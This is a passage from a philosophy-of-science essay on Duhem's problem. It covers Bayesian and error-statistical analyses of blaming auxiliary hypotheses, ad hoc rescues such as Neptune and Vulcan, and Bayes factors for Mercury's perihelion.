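The odds on $T$ go from 9 to $9/(1 + 0.02 \times 1.5)$, or 8.74. The odds on $A$ go from 1.5 to $0.02 \times 0.1 \times 1.5$, or 0.003. The chance of 1 in 20 cancels out of both formulas because it is a factor in the likelihood for every case that the failed prediction doesn't rule out. Dorling had originally thought the precision of astronomy helped to produce the lopsided result, but this cancellation showed him that it didn't.

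Precision does matter when a prediction succeeds. Suppose Laplace had been right, so that $T$ and $A$ together entailed $E$, and the other three likelihoods were unchanged. Then $E$ would have a probability of 0.62 if Newton's theory is true and 0.0206 if it is false, which multiplies the odds on the theory by 30 and raises its probability to 0.996. If rougher observations had raised the probability of 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, the factor would have been only about 4.

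After Adams's correction, $E$ has a probability of 0.02 if Newton's theory is true and still 0.0206 if it is false. The acceleration is now almost equally improbable either way, so it hardly bears on the theory. If Dorling has guessed their opinions correctly, the astronomers who celebrated in 1787 and were untroubled after 1853 were therefore consistent.

### The rivals matter more than the priors

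Dorling chose his numbers to match the history, so the result should be checked with others. He thinks astronomers might have given $A$ a probability anywhere from a little below 0.5 to about 0.99. The middle column below shows his results for three pairs of priors, with the theory's prior first in each pair. The last column shows the results of the same formulas when $r$ is 1, meaning that every rival would have predicted the observed acceleration if the auxiliary assumption were true.

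| Priors | Posteriors if 2 percent of rivals explain the result | Posteriors if all rivals explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.897 and 0.003 | 0.783 and 0.130 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.75 and 0.165 | 0.083 and 0.908 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.56 and 0.067 | 0.130 and 0.783 |

Dorling concludes that how well the rivals fit the evidence usually matters much more than which hypothesis was more probable to begin with. The less probable hypothesis loses more in the last column, as seems natural when the two cannot both be true, but not in the middle column. An astronomer who was 99 percent sure that the tides didn't matter, and only 90 percent sure of Newton's theory, should still end up blaming the assumption about the tides. Someone who was only 60 percent sure of Newton's theory should barely change their mind about it.

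Dorling admits that some of the apparent stability comes from the probability scale, since the fall from 0.9 to 0.75 cuts the odds on Newton's theory from 9:1 to 3:1.

The result can also depend heavily on the 2 percent figure, which Dorling got by estimating opinions, not by counting theories. Suppose an astronomer thought instead that 20 percent of the rivals could explain the acceleration. If she had given $A$ a prior of 0.6, the change makes little difference, and Newton's theory ends at 0.87. If she had given it 0.99, Newton's theory falls to 0.30 and the auxiliary assumption ends at 0.66, so the blame moves to the theory. Dorling's result is therefore robust for astronomers who already had some doubts about the Earth's rotation, but for those who had almost none, it depends on a number that would have been hard to defend to within a factor of ten.

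The formulas depend on two other assumptions. The first is that the theory and the auxiliary assumption are independent, which often fails when the auxiliary assumption is about equipment. For example, physicists who test a theory of light with lenses may have designed the lenses using that theory. The second is that once the auxiliary assumption is dropped, the theory explains the result no better or worse than its rivals. Dorling points out that a theory can get the size of an effect wrong but still be the only one that leads us to expect the effect at all. If the prior for $A$ is still 0.6, and $E$ has a probability of 0.5 if only $T$ is true, 0.05 if only $A$ is true, and 0.1 if both are false, then the failure nearly triples the odds on the theory. Some other result, such as no effect, would have lowered those odds.

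### Marx and Freud

Dorling thinks that social scientists can seldom blame an auxiliary assumption as reasonably as the astronomers did, because it is usually easy to find a plausible rival theory that predicts the awkward result. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline in the long run under capitalism, and they rose. A Marxist might keep the theory and give up an auxiliary assumption, for example that workers could not win concessions from their employers. But Marx needed that assumption to be nearly certain, since he also used it to predict a revolution. According to Dorling, the rival theories, taken together, gave rising living standards a probability of nearly 1. This matches the case in the table where the priors are 0.9 for the theory and 0.99 for the assumption and all the rivals explain the result, so the theory's probability falls to 0.083.

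Dorling probably overstates how well the rivals did. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, two of the leading economists before Marx, also expected wages to stay close to what workers needed to survive. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on this. If only half of the rivals' probability went to theories that predicted the rise in wages, the probability of Marx's theory would still fall to 0.15.

Dorling's other example is Freud, who inferred from a patient's dream about white wolves that as a small child the patient had seen his parents having sex in a particular position. (Dorling calls the patient Little Hans, but the dream belongs to another patient, known as the Wolf Man.) Dorling says the parents denied it, and a Freudian could answer that they had repressed the memory. But if Freud was wrong and the parents were honest, we should expect a denial anyway, so someone who rejects Freud can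 explain it without repression. By contrast, tidal friction protected Newton's theory because almost no rival could explain the acceleration without it.

Two examples can't show that the social sciences in general are like this, and plenty of failed predictions in economics are problems for every available theory. Dorling's test is still useful without the generalisation, and it gives a more specific complaint about Freud than Popper's. Popper complained that Freud's theory fitted every possible case, but here the theory did make a prediction and was defended poorly.

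### Learning only that something is wrong

In a 2001 article, *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, Michael Strevens objected to Dorling's approach on the grounds that evidence can change the probability of an auxiliary assumption in ways unrelated to the refutation. Suppose Davis's team had reported a low count and noted that a valve had leaked. The count conflicts with the solar theory and the auxiliary assumptions taken together. The note makes it less likely that the chemists had recovered nearly all the argon, and it would have done so even if the count had matched the prediction. As Dietrich and Honenberger describe Strevens's view, only the effect of the conflict belongs to Duhem's problem, and a calculation that also includes the effect of the note avoids the problem instead of solving it.

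Strevens therefore asks how the probabilities should change if all we learn is that $T$ and $A$ are not both true. Write $Q$ for the new probability. The part of $T$'s probability that survives is the part where $A$ is false, which is $P(T)\,(1 - P(A \mid T))$. Dividing by the probability that $T$ and $A$ are not both true gives

$$Q(T) = \frac{P(T)\,(1 - P(A \mid T))}{1 - P(A \mid T)\,P(T)}$$

and the formula for $A$ is the same with the letters exchanged. It does not require $T$ and $A$ to be independent. If they are, Dorling's priors give

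$$Q(T) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.54} = 0.783 \qquad Q(A) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{1 - 0.54} = 0.130$$

These numbers are already in the first row of the last table, under "all rivals explain it", and this is not a coincidence. Dorling gives a formula for what he calls a crucial experiment, in which the theory predicts one result and its rivals predict the result that scientists actually observe:

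$$\text{new odds on } T = P(\text{not-}A) \times \text{old odds on } T$$

Strevens's formula agrees with Dorling's expression when $T$ and $A$ are independent. The surviving probability of $T$ is then $P(T)\,P(\text{not-}A)$, the whole probability of not-$T$ survives, and the ratio of the two is Dorling's expression. The formulas agree because, when every rival predicts the result, $E$ has the same likelihood in all three surviving cases and so shows only that $T$ and $A$ are not both true.

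We can split Dorling's lunar calculation into two steps. An astronomer who learned only that Newton's theory and the auxiliary assumption could not both be right would lower her probability for Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.783 and for the auxiliary assumption from 0.6 to 0.130. She would then take into account the actual acceleration and how badly the rivals explained it. This second step, which makes the case surprising, brings Newton's theory back up to 0.897 and takes the auxiliary assumption down to 0.003. Strevens wants to call only the first step a solution to Duhem's problem.

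Strevens's formula also has a simple consequence for comparing the two hypotheses:

$$Q(T) - Q(A) = \frac{P(T) - P(A)}{P(\text{not both true})}$$

After a failed prediction, whichever was more probable beforehand, the theory or the auxiliary assumption, always remains more probable, and the gap between them widens. Strevens therefore advises scientists to test a theory using the most probable auxiliary assumptions they can find. If the prediction fails, a theory with a prior probability of 0.9 falls only to 0.783 when the assumption's prior was 0.6, but to 0.083 when it was 0.99.

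Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 with a lottery example, which Dietrich and Honenberger repeat. The lottery has eleven tickets, each equally likely to win.

- $T$ is the claim that the winner is one of tickets 1 to 5, or ticket 11.
- $A$ is the claim that the winner is one of tickets 4 to 9.
- $E$ is the evidence that the winner is one of tickets 1 to 3 or 6 to 9.

Each claim covers six tickets, so both have a prior of 6/11. They are both true only if ticket 4 or 5 wins, and $E$ excludes those tickets, so it refutes the pair. Of the seven tickets that remain, three make $T$ true and four make $A$ true, so the posteriors are 3/7 and 4/7. Strevens's formula gives 4/9 for each, because it gives two hypotheses with the same prior the same posterior. For $A$ the formula gives a fall, when the probability actually rises from 0.545 to 0.571. The difference comes from ticket 11,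 which made only $T$ true. $E$ excludes that ticket too, but its exclusion has nothing to do with the conflict between the two claims.

Strevens answered that Fitelson and Waterman had misinterpreted him. His formula isolates one part of the evidence's effect, and it gives the whole effect only when the other parts are small. He didn't deny that there are cases like the lottery. Fitelson and Waterman wrote in a 2007 rejoinder that his reply was useful but didn't resolve their main worries. They had already argued that in the cases where the formula applies, the content of the evidence makes no difference, because the priors alone determine the result.

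Strevens is right that the two effects are different, and separating them makes Dorling's calculation easier to understand. But a scientist deciding what to doubt needs the total effect. To know whether the other effects are small enough to ignore, she has to ask how probable the evidence is in each surviving case, and once she has those likelihoods she can do Dorling's calculation anyway.

Dietrich and Honenberger think that philosophers in this debate have been working on two problems. In the *logical* problem, we know only that $T$ and $A$ together rule out $E$ and that $E$ happened. They agree with Duhem that this problem has no solution, because nothing in this information distinguishes $T$ from $A$. The *epistemic* problem also includes whatever else scientists know about the hypotheses and the experiment, and scientists solve problems of this kind every day. Dorling's priors and likelihoods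 are extra information, and so are Strevens's priors. On their view, Strevens set too strict a standard by trying to use as little extra information as possible, and a good method can use many kinds of relevant information.

This distinction makes Duhem's problem much less puzzling. It also shifts the disagreement to whether the extra information is reliable.

### Finding the fault

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, a chapter of her book on experimental error, calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem". The task is to start from the hypothesis the scientists blamed and find probabilities that make Bayes' theorem agree with them. If $T$ and $A$ exchanged roles, the same numbers would put the blame on Newton's theory instead of the assumption about the tides. Duhem wanted to know which hypothesis was actually false, and Mayo argues that his problem returns when we try to justify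 the probabilities.

She doubts several of those probabilities. A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for the catch-all, which has to cover every alternative nobody had thought of. The likelihoods are supposed to describe how astronomers would have bet on the size of the acceleration before anyone had observed it, and she says she has no idea what those odds would have been. She also thinks 0.003 is much too low. Before the failure, there was only lukewarm evidence that the Earth's rotation was steady. The failure gave astronomers a reason not to blame Newton's theory, but in her view it didn't give them positive evidence that the Earth was slowing down.

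Howson and Urbach, by contrast, worked through an example much like Dorling's and concluded that the Bayesian model is "essentially correct". Mayo replies that being able to reconstruct a verdict afterwards is no evidence that the model is correct. Even John Earman, who thinks the Bayesian apparatus illuminates Duhem's problem, calls the result only a "highly qualified success".

Mayo proposes testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. A failed prediction counts against the theory only if scientists have ruled out errors in the auxiliary assumptions, using tests that would probably have detected them. Scientists should blame an auxiliary assumption only if the claim that it is false has passed the same kind of test. If neither condition is met, they should say that they don't yet know where the fault lies. Her example is the 1919 eclipse, when one set of photographs disagreed with Einstein's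 prediction. Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. His well-known belief in Einstein's theory only made his opponents more suspicious, so he had to argue from a detailed analysis of the photographs that the mirror was at fault.

Dietrich and Honenberger illustrate such a search with a genetics case taken from the philosopher Lindley Darden. In 1905 the French biologist Lucien Cuénot reported on crosses between yellow mice that each carried one yellow factor and one non-yellow factor. Mendel's theory predicted three yellow offspring for each one of another colour. Cuénot got about 2.55, and he could not find any yellow mice that bred true. Both he and the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan proposed changes to Mendel's theory. Cuénot suggested that eggs and sperm carrying the yellow factor do not combine with each other, and Morgan suggested that sex cells are never purely of one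 type.

William Castle and Clarence Little instead questioned the unstated assumption that every kind of embryo is equally likely to survive. If embryos with two yellow factors die, no yellow mice will breed true, and the colour ratio should be 2 to 1. Litters should also be smaller, and they were. Litter size helped to locate the fault because it was more direct evidence of embryo survival. The colour ratio alone could not have done this, since all three proposals were designed to account for it.

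Something similar eventually happened with the Moon. If the Earth's rotation, which astronomers used as their clock, runs slow, then the Sun and the planets should also seem to run ahead of their predicted positions, each in proportion to how fast it moves. In 1939 the British Astronomer Royal, Harold Spencer Jones, showed that the Sun, Mercury and Venus do. This was a much better reason to blame the Earth's rotation than the Moon's acceleration alone.

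Bayesians can accept nearly all of this, because a separate test of an auxiliary assumption is more evidence about it. Suppose that before Adams's correction astronomers had measured the Earth's rotation so well that they gave $A$ a probability of 0.999. With Dorling's other numbers unchanged, the failed prediction would have lowered the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.30 and that of $A$ to about 0.67. The failure greatly lowers the theory's probability only when scientists have good independent evidence for the auxiliary assumption, which is very close to Mayo's rule.

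Separate tests can also supply the likelihoods. Dietrich and Honenberger report an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober in which a biologist expects a cell to be stained, but it looks unstained. She has used one of two microscopes and doesn't know which. Tests on 100 stained and 100 unstained cells have shown how each one performs:

| Cell looks unstained | First microscope | Second microscope |
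|---|---|---|
| When it is stained | 6 percent | 14 percent |
| When it is unstained | 98 percent | 99 percent |

The observation favours "unstained" over "stained" by a factor of about 16 if she used the first microscope and about 7 if she used the second. It favours the second microscope over the first by a factor of at most 2.3. If she was initially 90 percent sure that the cell was stained and thought the two microscopes equally likely, she should now be 48 percent sure that it was stained and 60 percent sure that she used the second microscope. The priors are her personal judgements, but anyone can check the likelihoods by repeating the tests.

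Mayo also argues that, since the theory and the auxiliary assumption are independent, an opinion about one should not affect the assessment of the other. This is correct until the prediction fails. After that, we know they are not both true, so any evidence for one is evidence against the other. An astronomer in 1853 with overwhelming evidence for Newton's theory therefore had a reason to suspect that the tides were responsible for the failure, even though she hadn't measured them. She could not expect this reason to persuade someone who doubted Newton. Mayo is right that scientists who disagree about a theory need evidence about the auxiliary assumption that doesn't depend on the theory.

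The Bayesian reply cannot provide a test of Dorling's 2 percent, because nobody can examine a sample of the theories that might replace Newton's as biologists can examine 200 cells under a microscope. Mayo's method does not need the 2 percent figure, but it will sometimes give no answer, as it would have done for decades in the case of the Moon.

### Can Popper's account do the same?

Bayesians have sometimes claimed that only their theory can deal with Duhem's problem. Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, defends Popper against this claim. Auxiliary assumptions are hypotheses, so scientists can test them severely and appraise how well they have stood up, as they do theories. Rowbottom argues that these appraisals can guide scientists after a failed prediction, and that an account based on corroboration does this as well as the Bayesian one.

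The defence works quite well for the Moon. By 1853 Newton's theory had passed many severe tests, and hardly anyone had tested the assumption that the Earth spins steadily. A follower of Popper could therefore recommend looking at the Earth's rotation first, without giving either hypothesis a probability. Popper's rules would also require the new hypothesis about the tides to have testable consequences of its own, and it did, because it implied that the Sun and planets should appear to speed up as well.

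Salmon's objection to corroboration applies here too, since it is not clear why a poorly corroborated assumption is more likely to be the false one. Rowbottom's defenders could reply that they are only choosing what to test next, which requires no claim about what is likely. But laboratories have limited time and money, and it would be odd to spend them on the tides if the tides were no more likely to be at fault than anything else.

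The two accounts can also give different advice. In the last row of Dorling's table, the auxiliary assumption starts with a probability of 0.9 and the theory with 0.6. Suppose these numbers reflect their records in earlier tests. A scientist who compares only those records will suspect the theory. On Dorling's figures, she should suspect the auxiliary assumption, whose probability falls to 0.067, because almost none of the theory's rivals could have explained the result either. Popper did want scientists to compare theories, but a follower of his would have to add a separate rule about checking how the rivals perform, since the corroboration of the theory and of the auxiliary assumption doesn't include it.

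## Adding a hypothesis to save a theory: Neptune and Vulcan

An astronomer who blames an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction still has to replace it. For the Moon, the replacement was a slowing Earth. If some replacement is always available, a theory's supporters could keep it for ever by inventing a new one after each failure. Philosophers call the bad replacements *ad hoc*, Latin for "to this". An ad hoc hypothesis is added to remove a conflict with the evidence but brings no new testable consequence or independent support.

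It is harder to say how to recognise when adding a hypothesis to save a theory is legitimate. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice tried to rescue Newton's theory of gravitation by proposing an unseen planet. His prediction of Neptune became one of the most famous successes in science, but his second planet, Vulcan, was never found.

### Two missing planets

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers calculated its path from Newton's theory, allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, but its observed positions drifted away from that path. In 1837 Eugène Bouvard, who was preparing new tables of its motion, wrote to the British Astronomer Royal, George Airy, that the errors were large and growing. Airy wondered whether the law of gravity might fail at such distances. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, working separately, instead gave up the assumption that no unknown planet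 was disturbing Uranus. They used the errors to calculate an orbit for a planet that would cause them. Le Verrier sent his result to the Berlin Observatory, and on 23 September 1846, the day the letter arrived, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported an unexplained motion in Mercury's orbit. The point of the orbit closest to the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this motion per century. Le Verrier put the excess at 38 arcseconds, and later astronomers put it at 43. He proposed that a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was circling inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then wrote to say that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him and believed him, and the proposed planet was soon named Vulcan.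 Astronomers looked for it on the face of the Sun and beside the Sun during eclipses. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings, and by the 1890s most astronomers had given up on it.

When Le Verrier proposed Neptune and Vulcan, the two hypotheses were about equally reasonable. Each planet was supposed to be an ordinary body that obeyed Newton's laws, and astronomers could look for it. If anything, Vulcan had the better case, because the same idea had already worked for Neptune. A test that scientists can use at the time to judge whether such a rescue is legitimate should therefore accept both hypotheses. A test that accepts only Neptune must rely on what astronomers found out later.

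### More testable than before

Popper offers a test that scientists can apply when a hypothesis is added. In section 20 of his book, he accepts the addition only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that it "prohibits more" than before. He says scientists should treat the result as a new system and ask whether it would be a real advance. He quotes the chemist Joseph Black, who warned in lectures published in 1803 that a "nice adaptation of conditions" will make almost any hypothesis fit the facts, which pleases the imagination but adds nothing to our knowledge.

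Both planets satisfy Popper's rule because adding them makes Newton's theory more testable. With Le Verrier's planet, the theory rules out an empty patch of sky where Galle pointed his telescope, which it allows with only the known planets. A planet inside Mercury's orbit should sometimes cross the Sun, so a long enough watch without a crossing could count against it. Popper's rule has an exception for small matters. If a measurement can't be repeated, scientists may suppose that it was a mistake, even though this makes nothing more testable.

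Popper's example of a bad way to save a theory caused him trouble. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether by comparing the travel times of light along two perpendicular arms. They found a much smaller difference than the ether theory implied. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink slightly in the direction of motion. At the Earth's orbital speed, the shrinkage would be about one part in 200 million, just enough to hide the effect. In 1934 Popper wrote that this hypothesis "had no falsifiable consequences" and only restored agreement between the theory and the experiment.

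That was wrong. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had already tested the hypothesis in the early 1930s, using arms of unequal length. If shrinkage were the only effect of moving through the ether, the difference between the two travel times would change as the Earth's speed through the ether changed, but it did not. Popper added a footnote that began "This is a mistake", but he kept the example, arguing that the contraction hypothesis is less testable than special relativity and so illustrates "degrees of adhocness".

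The footnote saves part of the rule, since a rescue can be more or less testable. But physicists had called the contraction ad hoc when it was testable, which suggests they objected to something else. Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, argues that they wanted an explanation. His example is the theory that all bread nourishes. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. One could save the theory by saying that all bread nourishes except the bread in that village in that month. The exception is true, but it doesn't explain why this bread was different. Saying that the bread contained ergot, a poison, does explain it.

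Smid calls a solution ad hoc if it doesn't explain how the problem arose, or has no good explanation behind it, when it would be reasonable to ask for both. He rejects the popular idea that a rescue needs independent evidence. Before Galle observed Neptune, the only evidence for it was the motion of Uranus, and Smid knows of no sign that scientists thought the hypothesis ad hoc. Vulcan was not ad hoc by his definition either, because the planet, had it existed, would have explained exactly why Mercury's perihelion moved faster than predicted.

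This seems the right verdict on Vulcan, and Smid's definition fits the contraction better than Popper's. But the definition relies on a judgement about which explanations are good enough, and people who disagree about the theory will often disagree about that too. "Ad hoc" may also not have a single meaning. Smid thinks it means the same in physics as in philosophy. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin assumed that scientists share one concept when he proposed five conditions that a hypothesis must meet to be ad hoc. Votsis calls this assumption misguided in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*.

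### Judging a series of changes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes Lakatos's work on science as a radical revision of Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968), he judges *research programmes*, each a series of theories that share a *hard core*. The hard core of Newton's programme is his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Around it is a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number of planets. Scientists working in the programme agree that when a prediction fails, they will change the belt and not the core.

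Popper would have called this a policy of making excuses, but Lakatos accepts it if the programme is *progressive*, meaning that changes to its belt lead to new predictions and at least some of these come true. A programme is *degenerating* if the changes only catch up with already known facts, or if the new predictions keep failing. Adding Neptune was a progressive change. Adding Vulcan also led to new predictions, but none of them came true.

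In *Methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos invents a story about a planet that strays from its Newtonian path. A physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling it. Astronomers build a larger telescope to look for the unseen planet but find nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite sent to find the cloud also finds nothing, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal is testable and would have been a triumph if it had succeeded. Popper's rule, applied to one proposal at a time, would let the physicist go on indefinitely, but Lakatos's standard makes it possible to count the failures across the whole series.

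Lakatos's standard doesn't specify how many added hypotheses are too many. He allowed that a degenerating programme might recover, and that a scientist could reasonably stay with it in that hope as long as she was honest about its record. Paul Feyerabend replied that such a standard has no practical force, because if waiting a little is reasonable, so is waiting a little longer. This objection is serious if the standard is meant to determine when a scientist should abandon a programme. It matters less for dividing up research money, which only requires knowing which programme has done better lately.

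Whether a prediction counts as new also depends on the definition of "new". If it means previously unknown, Einstein made no new prediction when he derived Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds from general relativity in 1915, because the figure had been in print for decades. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a fact is new for a theory if nobody used it to construct the theory. By that definition, the 43 arcseconds are new for general relativity, which has no constant that Einstein could have adjusted to fit Mercury, but not for Vulcan, because Le Verrier worked out the planet's possible masses from Mercury's motion.

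### The price of an adjustable parameter

Bayesians can put a number on this difference. When a theory has an adjustable parameter $\theta$, such as the effect of an unseen planet, they don't use the likelihood of the data at the best-fitting value. They use the *marginal likelihood*, which is the likelihood averaged over all the values the parameter might have had. For a theory $T$ and evidence $E$,

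$$P(E \mid T) = \int w(\theta)\, P(E \mid T, \theta)\, d\theta$$

where the weight $w(\theta)$ is the probability that $T$ gave to each value before anyone looked at the data.

Suppose someone adds to Newton's theory an unseen body that could move Mercury's perihelion by anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds per century, with all values equally probable. The measured excess is 43, with a standard error of 0.5. If she chooses the body's mass to match the measurement exactly, the likelihood is 0.8. (Likelihoods here are probability densities, measured per arcsecond, and only their ratio matters.) Averaged over the whole range, the likelihood is only 0.01, so the freedom to choose the mass lowers the likelihood by a factor of 80. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* calls this penalty an Ockham factor, after the medieval philosopher who recommended simple explanations. Its size depends on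 how wide the range of possible values was compared with the range that fits the data.

The exception for Pont-Saint-Esprit has no visible parameter, but choosing it afterwards carries the same penalty as choosing Vulcan's mass afterwards. Before August 1951, any of tens of thousands of French villages could have been the exception, in that month or any other, so the claim that it would be this village in this month had a tiny prior probability.

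The penalty makes it costly to add hypotheses, but a rescue can be worth the cost. Costa demonstrates this with a formula for the planet beyond Uranus. Let $y_i$ be the error in the predicted position of Uranus at the $i$-th observation, and let $g_i$ be the error that an unseen planet of some standard mass, on a given orbit, would cause at that date. Then $y_i = A g_i$ plus random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, where $A$ depends on the planet's actual mass. If there is no planet, $A$ is zero. If there is one, Costa gives $A$ a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\tau$. The Bayes factor for the planet, against no planet, is

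$$B = (1+L)^{-1/2} \exp\!\left(\frac{z^2 L}{2(1+L)}\right)$$

$$L = \frac{\tau^2 \sum g_i^2}{\sigma^2} \qquad z = \frac{\sum g_i y_i}{\sigma \sqrt{\sum g_i^2}}$$

The observations determine $A$ with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$. So $z$ is the number of standard errors between the best-fitting $A$ and zero, and $L$ is the squared ratio of the prior width to that standard error. The first factor in $B$ is the penalty, and the second is the reward for fitting the pattern.

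Suppose the prior is a hundred times as wide as the standard error, so that $L$ is 10,000:

| $z$ | Bayes factor for the planet |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2,700 |
| 10 | $5 \times 10^{19}$ |

A pattern two standard errors from zero, which many scientists would treat as a discovery, is evidence against the planet by about 14 to 1. At just over three standard errors, the evidence favors neither side, and beyond that the evidence for the planet grows very quickly.

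Costa concludes that the planet was virtually certain before Galle saw it. The formula doesn't quite support this. It treats the orbit as known, but Le Verrier and Adams had to search for one, and both put the planet much too far from the Sun. Averaging over a thousand possible orbits could divide the Bayes factor by as much as a thousand, though this would hardly matter if $z$ was 10. More importantly, the formula compares a planet with random error, and by the 1840s nobody thought random error explained the discrepancies in Uranus's orbit. The serious alternative was Airy's idea that the law of gravity was different so far from the Sun. To compare the two explanations, astronomers needed to know what pattern of errors a different law would produce.

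Costa also treats a rise in marginal likelihood as the exact version of what Lakatos calls progress, but one can occur without the other. The marginal likelihood of Newton's theory with an eighth planet was already high in August 1846, because it depends on the observations of Uranus. Lakatos would not have counted the added planet as progress until Galle observed it that September.

### Mercury in numbers

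Costa's second model concerns Mercury. The measured excess is 43 arcseconds per century, with a standard error of 0.5. Under Newton's theory with Vulcan, the true excess follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 20. The marginal likelihood is then also a bell curve around zero, with variance $20^2 + 0.5^2$, and its height at 43 is about 0.002.

The next step brings in the searches. Costa represents all of them by a single measurement of Vulcan's effect, with a result of zero and a standard error of 5. Combining this with the prior narrows the standard deviation from 20 to

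$$\left(\frac{1}{20^2} + \frac{1}{5^2}\right)^{-1/2} \approx 4.85$$

An excess of 43 is now nearly nine standard deviations from zero. General relativity predicts a definite value of about 43, so its likelihood is the height of the measurement's bell curve at the centre.

| Theory | Likelihood of 43 arcseconds | Factor in favour of general relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Newton with Vulcan, before the searches | 0.0020 | 400 |
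| Newton with Vulcan, after the searches | $1.1 \times 10^{-18}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ |
| General relativity | 0.80 | |

(Costa's paper has $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$ and $6 \times 10^{17}$, which are slips in the arithmetic and don't affect the argument.)

The model gives the right direction and shows that the same hypothesis can be a reasonable rescue in 1859 and a hopeless one forty years later. But we learn little about Mercury from the size of the final factor, because it comes almost entirely from the standard error of 5, which is only a guess. If the searches had been half as good, with a standard error of 10, the factor would be 400 billion times smaller, at 1.8 million. With a standard error of 20, it would be 2,900.

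The factor in favour of general relativity is so large partly because the bell curve falls steeply far from its centre. Suppose we allow one chance in a thousand that the searches were worthless, perhaps because Vulcan was much darker than anyone expected. Few people would trust nineteenth-century eclipse observations even that much. Then the likelihood of 43 arcseconds can't fall below a thousandth of 0.002, and the factor can't exceed about 400,000.

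Centring the prior on zero is also odd, because a planet inside Mercury's orbit and in roughly the same plane pushes Mercury's perihelion forward. Half of the prior therefore covers effects that Vulcan would not have had. Costa calls the standard deviation of 20 generous to Vulcan, but 43 would have been more generous. Using 43 and allowing only forward motion lowers the factor before the searches from 400 to about 70.

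The largest gap is the omission of ways to save Newton's theory other than Vulcan. The Sun might have been slightly flattened. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger proposed that the dust responsible for the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the sky near the Sun, was pulling on Mercury. The marginal likelihood of Newton's theory should be an average over all such rescues, weighted by how plausible each one was. If Seeliger's dust has a weight of only 1 percent, and its predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 arcseconds, it contributes 0.0001 to that average. General relativity is then ahead by a factor of at most 8,000, however strong the evidence against Vulcan.

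Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, make a more cautious calculation that avoids most of these problems by leaving the searches out. They compare general relativity with a "fudged" Newtonian theory, which can include any adjustable addition. Their measurement comes from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity and still believed in rings of matter around the Sun in 1921. Poor's figure was 41.6 arcseconds, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2. For the size of the effect under the fudged theory, they use a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, because an effect much above 100 arcseconds would also have visibly disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars. The resulting Bayes factor is 28.6 in favour of general relativity.

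Jefferys and Berger then check how much the factor depends on the width they chose. No width brings it below 27.8, and it is at least 15 for any prior, bell curve or not, that is symmetric around zero and falls away on both sides. Reporting these minimums is much better than reporting a single enormous number. The analysis also corrects Costa's claim that the evidence is overwhelming for all but absurd prior odds. A factor of 28.6 would still leave someone who started at a million to one against Einstein at about 35,000 to 1 against.

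The rest of Mercury's support for general relativity then has to come from the failed attempts to rescue Newton's theory, and Mayo thinks those failures made Mercury such good evidence. She argues in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) that general relativity passed a severe test by explaining the anomaly, because astronomers had known about it for so long and had tried so many ad hoc explanations. The bending of starlight, by contrast, was a new effect that nobody had yet tried to explain in other ways. A Bayesian can agree, since each rescue that astronomers ruled out lowered the marginal likelihood of Newton's theory. But the Bayesian has to know how thoroughly they ruled it out, and Costa's standard error of 5 was a guess at this.

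### What to believe in 1900

By 1900 astronomers had searched for Vulcan without finding it, and general relativity was still fifteen years away. They could not compare Newton's theory with Einstein's, but they still had to decide how far to trust Newton's.

Strevens (2001) also applied his formula for a refuted pair of hypotheses, used in the calculation about the Moon, to ad hoc hypotheses. A rescue replaces one auxiliary assumption with another. The more probable the discarded assumption was, the more the failed prediction lowers the theory's probability, however ingenious the replacement. This explains why the same move can be reasonable at one time and desperate at another. It also fits with Gershman (2019), who notes that psychologists tend to treat this kind of resistance to evidence as a flaw in reasoning, although in Neptune's case it led to a discovery.

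Let $T$ be the claim that Newton's law of gravitation is exactly right, and let $A$ be the claim that nothing else is wrong, meaning that there is no unseen matter near the Sun and no mistake in the calculations. A high prior for $T$ is reasonable, say 0.99, since Smith writes in *Closing the Loop* that by 1887 no scientific theory had been tested more extensively or more stringently than Newton's theory of gravity. In 1859 nobody knew much about the space inside Mercury's orbit, so suppose the prior for $A$ is 0.5. Together $T$ and $A$ rule out the extra 43 arcseconds, but Strevens's formula lowers the probability of $T$ only from 0.99 to 0.98, so Le Verrier was right not to worry about Newton's law.

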